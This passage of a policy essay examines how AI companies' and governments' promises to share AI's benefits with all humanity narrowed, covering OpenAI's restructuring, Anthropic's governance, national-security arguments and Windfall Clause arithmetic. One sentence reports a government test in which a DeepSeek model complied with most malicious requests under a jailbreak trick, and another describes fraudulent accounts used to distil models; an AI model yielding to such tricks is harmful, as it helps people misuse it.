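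Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the government cannot be a neutral regulator of companies it partly owns. He also says the plan differs from the funds in Norway and Alaska, which invest money from resources the state already owned or controlled. Sanders replies, in effect, that AI is built on "the collective knowledge of humanity". That reasoning supports sharing with all of humanity, but his bill would pay only people in America. The bill does not appear to have advanced since June.

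### Who can enforce these promises?

The profit cap was a legal term in OpenAI's agreements with its investors. The nonprofit had the most obvious reason to defend the cap, but its board unanimously approved the restructuring. When the restructuring took effect, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. The Windfall Clause would at least have made a separate distributor responsible for defending the commitment.

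The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, could have objected to OpenAI's restructuring but negotiated conditions instead. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a signed agreement with OpenAI. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists that state's terms, including that at least two Foundation directors not sit on the company's board. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from the critics' group Not For Private Gain, counts 20 concessions in all. The company's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders in decisions about safety and security, and the Foundation can stop the release of a model. The directors' duty is narrower than OpenAI's 2019 promise that the Charter would always come first, even at investors' expense.

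These conditions protect the Foundation's control and charitable purpose but do not entitle the public to a share of the profits. The Foundation's first commitment is $25 billion for health research and protecting society against AI's risks, which could do a lot of good but is very different from an equal payment to everyone. Fortune (2026) pointed out in July that the Foundation could even sell all its shares and still control the company. It also reported that California's attorney general was still investigating OpenAI and that no independent appraiser had confirmed that the nonprofit received fair value. OpenAI says that independent financial advisers advised the Foundation's board.

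Private lawsuits have achieved less. A federal court dismissed Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI in May 2026 because he had sued too late, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO on the Heels of SpaceX and Anthropic*.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit against shareholders' interests. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce that balance. In a listed company, a holding worth $2 million is enough if that is less than 2%. Members of the public cannot sue, even though they are supposed to benefit. Both companies filed confidential drafts for a stock-market listing in June 2026, but a listing would not give the public the right to sue.

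Anthropic's stated purpose includes "the long-term benefit of humanity", as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members are neither employees nor investors, can elect most of the directors. But the trust's special shares carry no right to profits, according to the press report *Anthropic prepares to give CEO Amodei, other founders supervoting shares*. The trust can therefore influence how Anthropic behaves, but it has no claim on profits that it could pass on to others.

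Anthropic's founders have made a more generous promise with their own money. Seven of them have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity, according to AI Coachella Valley (2026), a regional news site. Investors valued the company at about $965 billion in May 2026, so the pledge would be worth about $7.7 billion for every 1% of the company that the founders own. Charities generally can't sue for the money promised in a public pledge like this. The founders also choose the causes, so Larks's concern about executives racing to control huge philanthropic budgets applies here too.

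## What became of sharing with all humanity once AI was treated as a matter of national security?

From 2024, AI industry leaders increasingly described advanced AI as a source of national power that democracies had to gain and keep from China. They still promised broad benefits, but with conditions. Under Asilomar principle 23, developers were supposed to build superintelligence for all humanity "rather than one state or organization", but industry leaders were now promising benefits with one group of states in charge.

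### Benefits for allies

Altman set out this view in the Washington Post on 25 July 2024. He offered a choice between a world in which America and its allies build AI that "spreads the technology's benefits and opens access to it" and one in which authoritarian governments use AI to expand their power (quoted in Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat*). He called for a US-led coalition that would guard its lead, build more data centres and power plants, and set rules on exports and foreign investment. He also suggested an investment fund to help countries pay for computing, open to those that accepted democratic rules for AI.

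Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor who had worked at OpenAI, had gone further in June. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that America and its allies must reach superintelligence first. Once it was clear that they would win, they would offer China a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology in return for a promise of non-interference and a share of the "peaceful benefits". He models the deal on America's offer of help with civilian nuclear technology in exchange for limits on nuclear weapons.

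Bostrom wanted rivals to promise to share while nobody knew who would win, whereas Aschenbrenner would make the offer when America had least to gain from it. He does give America one reason to be generous, since a losing rival might attack Western projects in desperation. But he also expects a lead of a couple of years to let America destroy a rival's nuclear forces without serious losses. With that lead, even this reason would be gone, and China would know it when deciding whether to trust the offer.

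Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, would start sharing earlier. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024), which describes a coalition of democracies that would seek "robust military superiority (the stick)". The coalition would also offer to share "the benefits of powerful AI (the carrot)" with a growing number of countries in exchange for their support of its strategy for promoting democracy. It would isolate its worst adversaries until they were better off accepting the same bargain. The benefits might eventually reach everybody, but each person's share would depend on their government, even though people like the girl in Bostrom's Azerbaijani village bear part of the risk whatever their government decides.

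The American government adopted a more commercial version. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exporting the whole American AI "stack", from chips to applications, to countries willing to join an American alliance. OpenAI had started its own programme, OpenAI for Countries, two months earlier. It offered to help governments build data centres and provide their citizens with a localised ChatGPT, while the partners would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. An OpenAI official quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) praised the Trump administration for using foreign interest in American AI "to get reciprocal investment into U.S.-based infrastructure". The partners in such deals may gain a lot from the technology, but they pay for it as customers and investors.

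Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper *2028* also supports exporting American AI. It calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months over China and describes a good outcome as one where American AI is "the backbone of the global economy". It does not mention sharing profits. The United States has organised its partners' supply chains for minerals, chips, computing and models through an initiative called Pax Silica, which had 24 signatories by mid-2026, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*.

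### Promises that still cover everyone

Some leaders still promise AI to the whole world. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta presented broadly available "personal superintelligence" in July 2026 as a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments. OpenAI had spoken in June of a personal AGI for every person. Such a product could be worth a great deal to people who could never afford a good doctor or lawyer. But a company that promises wide availability can still set the price, choose which countries it serves and keep the profits.

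In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, called for a world AI cooperation organisation and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He offered to share Chinese experience and products, especially with developing countries, but China does not appear to have offered foreigners any of its companies' profits. Chinese companies have done more to widen access by publishing models that anyone can download and run. These releases are voluntary, though, and Anthropic wrote in May that Chinese labs seemed to be withholding their best models.

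America and China have also begun direct talks about AI. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. The reported agreements concern safety and do not commit either country to share profits or access.

### The case for keeping a lead

The military argument for refusing to share with rivals is serious. Aschenbrenner compares a lead in superintelligence to the technological lead America and its partners had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The two armies were similar in size, but the coalition's weapons and sensors were 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 soldiers, while at least 20,000 Iraqis died. If superintelligence compressed a century of military research into a decade, a lead of one to three years might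 be just as decisive.

Ordinary commercial AI already has military uses. Anthropic reports that China's army has used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic's Mythos Preview can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack, so a government that got such a model first could break into its rivals' infrastructure. AI could also replace the police and soldiers whose cooperation every dictator has needed so far.

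Aschenbrenner also argues that a large lead would make AI development safer, because a country two years ahead could spend six months checking whether its systems are under control, while a country two months ahead could not. He thinks a treaty is unlikely to solve this problem. In the 1980s America and the Soviet Union could cut their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of weapons, so a little cheating would not have changed the balance. With AI, a few months of secret work might give one side a decisive advantage.

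Anthropic adds that Chinese labs are less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations. In an American government test using a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, while American models complied with 8%. Anthropic competes with these labs and would gain from restrictions on them, but the differences are large.

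The race model that Bova and colleagues used partly supports the safety argument. In the earlier example with no pledge, doubling the winner's lead raises the chance of avoiding disaster from 20% to 40%. But if the campaign for a bigger lead also persuades each side that losing would be as bad as disaster, the chance falls back to 20%.

Several critics make this point without using the model. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that his account makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. In *Panda vs. Eagle*, Mark Brakel (2024) argues that cooperation with China would serve America's interests better than rivalry. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark says the plan for a democratic coalition to win the race threatens America's own security, because nobody yet knows how to control what the winner would build. I think the critics are right that hostility does harm, but that doesn't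 show that America could safely give its rivals everything it has, since much depends on what it would be giving them.

### Technology, access, control and profits

Researchers at GovAI distinguish several kinds of sharing in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis and colleagues, 2025). A country can share resources such as computing power, share access to AI systems, or share the money those systems earn. It could also share control over how companies develop AI systems.

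The security objection is strongest against sharing the technology itself, because a government with a copy of a model can remove its safeguards and put it to military use, and nobody can take the copy back.

Access is easier to limit, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. These limits are imperfect. Anthropic says that Chinese labs have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers and train their own systems on them, a practice called distillation. Even honest use can strengthen an army if it speeds up research on chips or materials. That risk is a reason to restrict some uses, but hardly a reason to withhold a medicine that AI helped to design.

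Sharing control would give a rival a say in what a company builds, and perhaps a chance to learn its secrets or obstruct its work for the army. *Hawkish nationalism vs international AI power*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, still argues for sharing some power as well as benefits, because rivals will have to cooperate to solve the hardest problems with AI, though it accepts that this would be difficult to arrange.

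The Windfall Clause would share only profits. A rival country could spend its share on weapons, but that share would be small. In the 2020 report's main example, a firm with $5 trillion in profit gives away $488 billion. If everyone alive today received an equal share, each person would get about $60, and China's 1.4 billion people would get about $83 billion between them. That is less than half a percent of China's current yearly output, and its government could collect only part of it in tax. The firm would keep about $4.5 trillion, 54 times China's share. It would also make the large payments only after earning a windfall, by which time its country would probably have the lead sought on national security grounds.

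Bostrom's original clause is harder to defend on these grounds. If a firm earned $10 trillion a year and gave away everything above $1 trillion, people in China would receive about $1.5 trillion a year. If their government could tax those payments, it could buy many weapons. The distributor could fund vaccines and clinics instead of sending cash, although that would still free money in the government's budget. The objection therefore applies to very large transfers of money, but it is a poor reason to share nothing.

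### Bostrom's open investment model

Bostrom returned to the problem in 2025 with a model that relies on ownership rather than promises to share. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, one or more companies develop AGI, and people, funds and governments anywhere can buy their shares. He would encourage even America's strategic rivals to invest, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them, impose special punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell.

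A rival that owned part of the leading company would lose money by sabotaging it and gain something if the company won. Influential shareholders at home and abroad would also have a reason to defend the company against seizure. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly suggested in 2020 that other countries would object if a government nationalised a firm that had promised to share its profits worldwide.

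Bostrom partly separates profits from control. Everyone might be able to buy shares with one vote each, but only citizens of countries that accepted a common framework for responsible AI could buy shares with ten votes each. He also points out that foreign governments could sue a public benefit corporation that neglected its mission, though under Delaware law they would first have to buy enough shares.

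Bostrom accepts that the military problem remains. The host government might refuse to export its best systems, so China would probably continue its own project even if it held shares. He claims only that China would hurry less than if America nationalised AGI and offered China nothing.

He also argues that open investment would be fairer than a national project. America has about 4.2% of the world's people, so a project owned by the US alone would leave out everyone else. He compares the two models using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. If a fraction of the population owns everything in equal parts, the coefficient is 1 minus that fraction, so a project owned equally by all Americans scores 0.96. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership around the world.

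The difference is modest. A coefficient of 0.91 would result if 9% of the world's people owned everything in equal shares, instead of 4.2%. The comparison also assumes that people would own AI companies in the same pattern as other companies. Founders and early investors hold large stakes in the leading private AI companies, so ownership of AI companies may be more unequal. Taxes on profits and dividends would help, since many governments would collect them and could spend the money on people who own no shares.

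If a company's value rose a hundredfold, someone who had invested $1,000 would have $100,000, but people without savings would receive nothing directly. Bostrom's 2014 clause would have paid both the same amount. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that automation could also take away poor countries' advantage in cheap labour, so the people least able to buy shares may be among those who need the money most.

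Bostrom calls this inequity "unfortunate" but asks what the realistic alternative is. Governments and charities could buy shares on behalf of the poor. If the gains were astronomical, even small donations could also provide a great deal. An owner of 1,000 galaxies who gave away 0.1% of them could provide ten solar systems for every person alive. Bostrom does not want to rely on such generosity, because the gains may be smaller and people may behave differently once they have won. His new model is easier for today's owners to accept than his old one, largely because they would have to give away much less.

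### Why did the circle narrow?

National security explains some of the change well. *Against Aschenbrenner* draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who found that twentieth-century governments facing threats to all humanity tended to put national security ahead of humanity's common interest. AI policy since 2024 fits this pattern. Altman, Amodei and the American government all made access depend on joining or supporting a coalition, citing rivalry with authoritarian states.

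National security explains the treatment of profits less well. Altman's 2021 plan already limited payments to Americans, three years before his Washington Post article. Some people did see AI as a contest with China by then, and that August Schmidt (2021), a former head of Google, urged democracies to unite against China's authoritarian use of AI. But Altman's plan was national simply because it was an American tax. The 2020 report had warned that taxes mostly benefit the country that collects them.

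The promises to humanity were also easy to drop because almost none were binding. The main exception was OpenAI's profit cap, which investors had an obvious reason to want removed regardless of what happened in China.

Politicians answer to voters at home, which helps explain why Trump and Sanders both proposed sharing only within America. Promising $1,000 to each of those voters is much easier to campaign on than promising $60 to each person on Earth.

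Companies may have adopted the language of security partly because it was useful to them. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* notes that Altman's article combined requests for infrastructure and better cybersecurity with an "undertone" that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. Governments have not consistently put security first. Philipp Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* points to commercial deals and looser export controls as departures from the response Aschenbrenner expected. Washington has made it easier for China to buy American chips, which suggests that beating China is not its overriding aim.

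The treatment of allies is the best evidence that security was not the main reason for keeping the profits at home. Fear of China might explain why a fund would exclude the Chinese, but none of the American wealth-fund proposals of 2026 would pay Canadians, Japanese or the citizens of any other ally.
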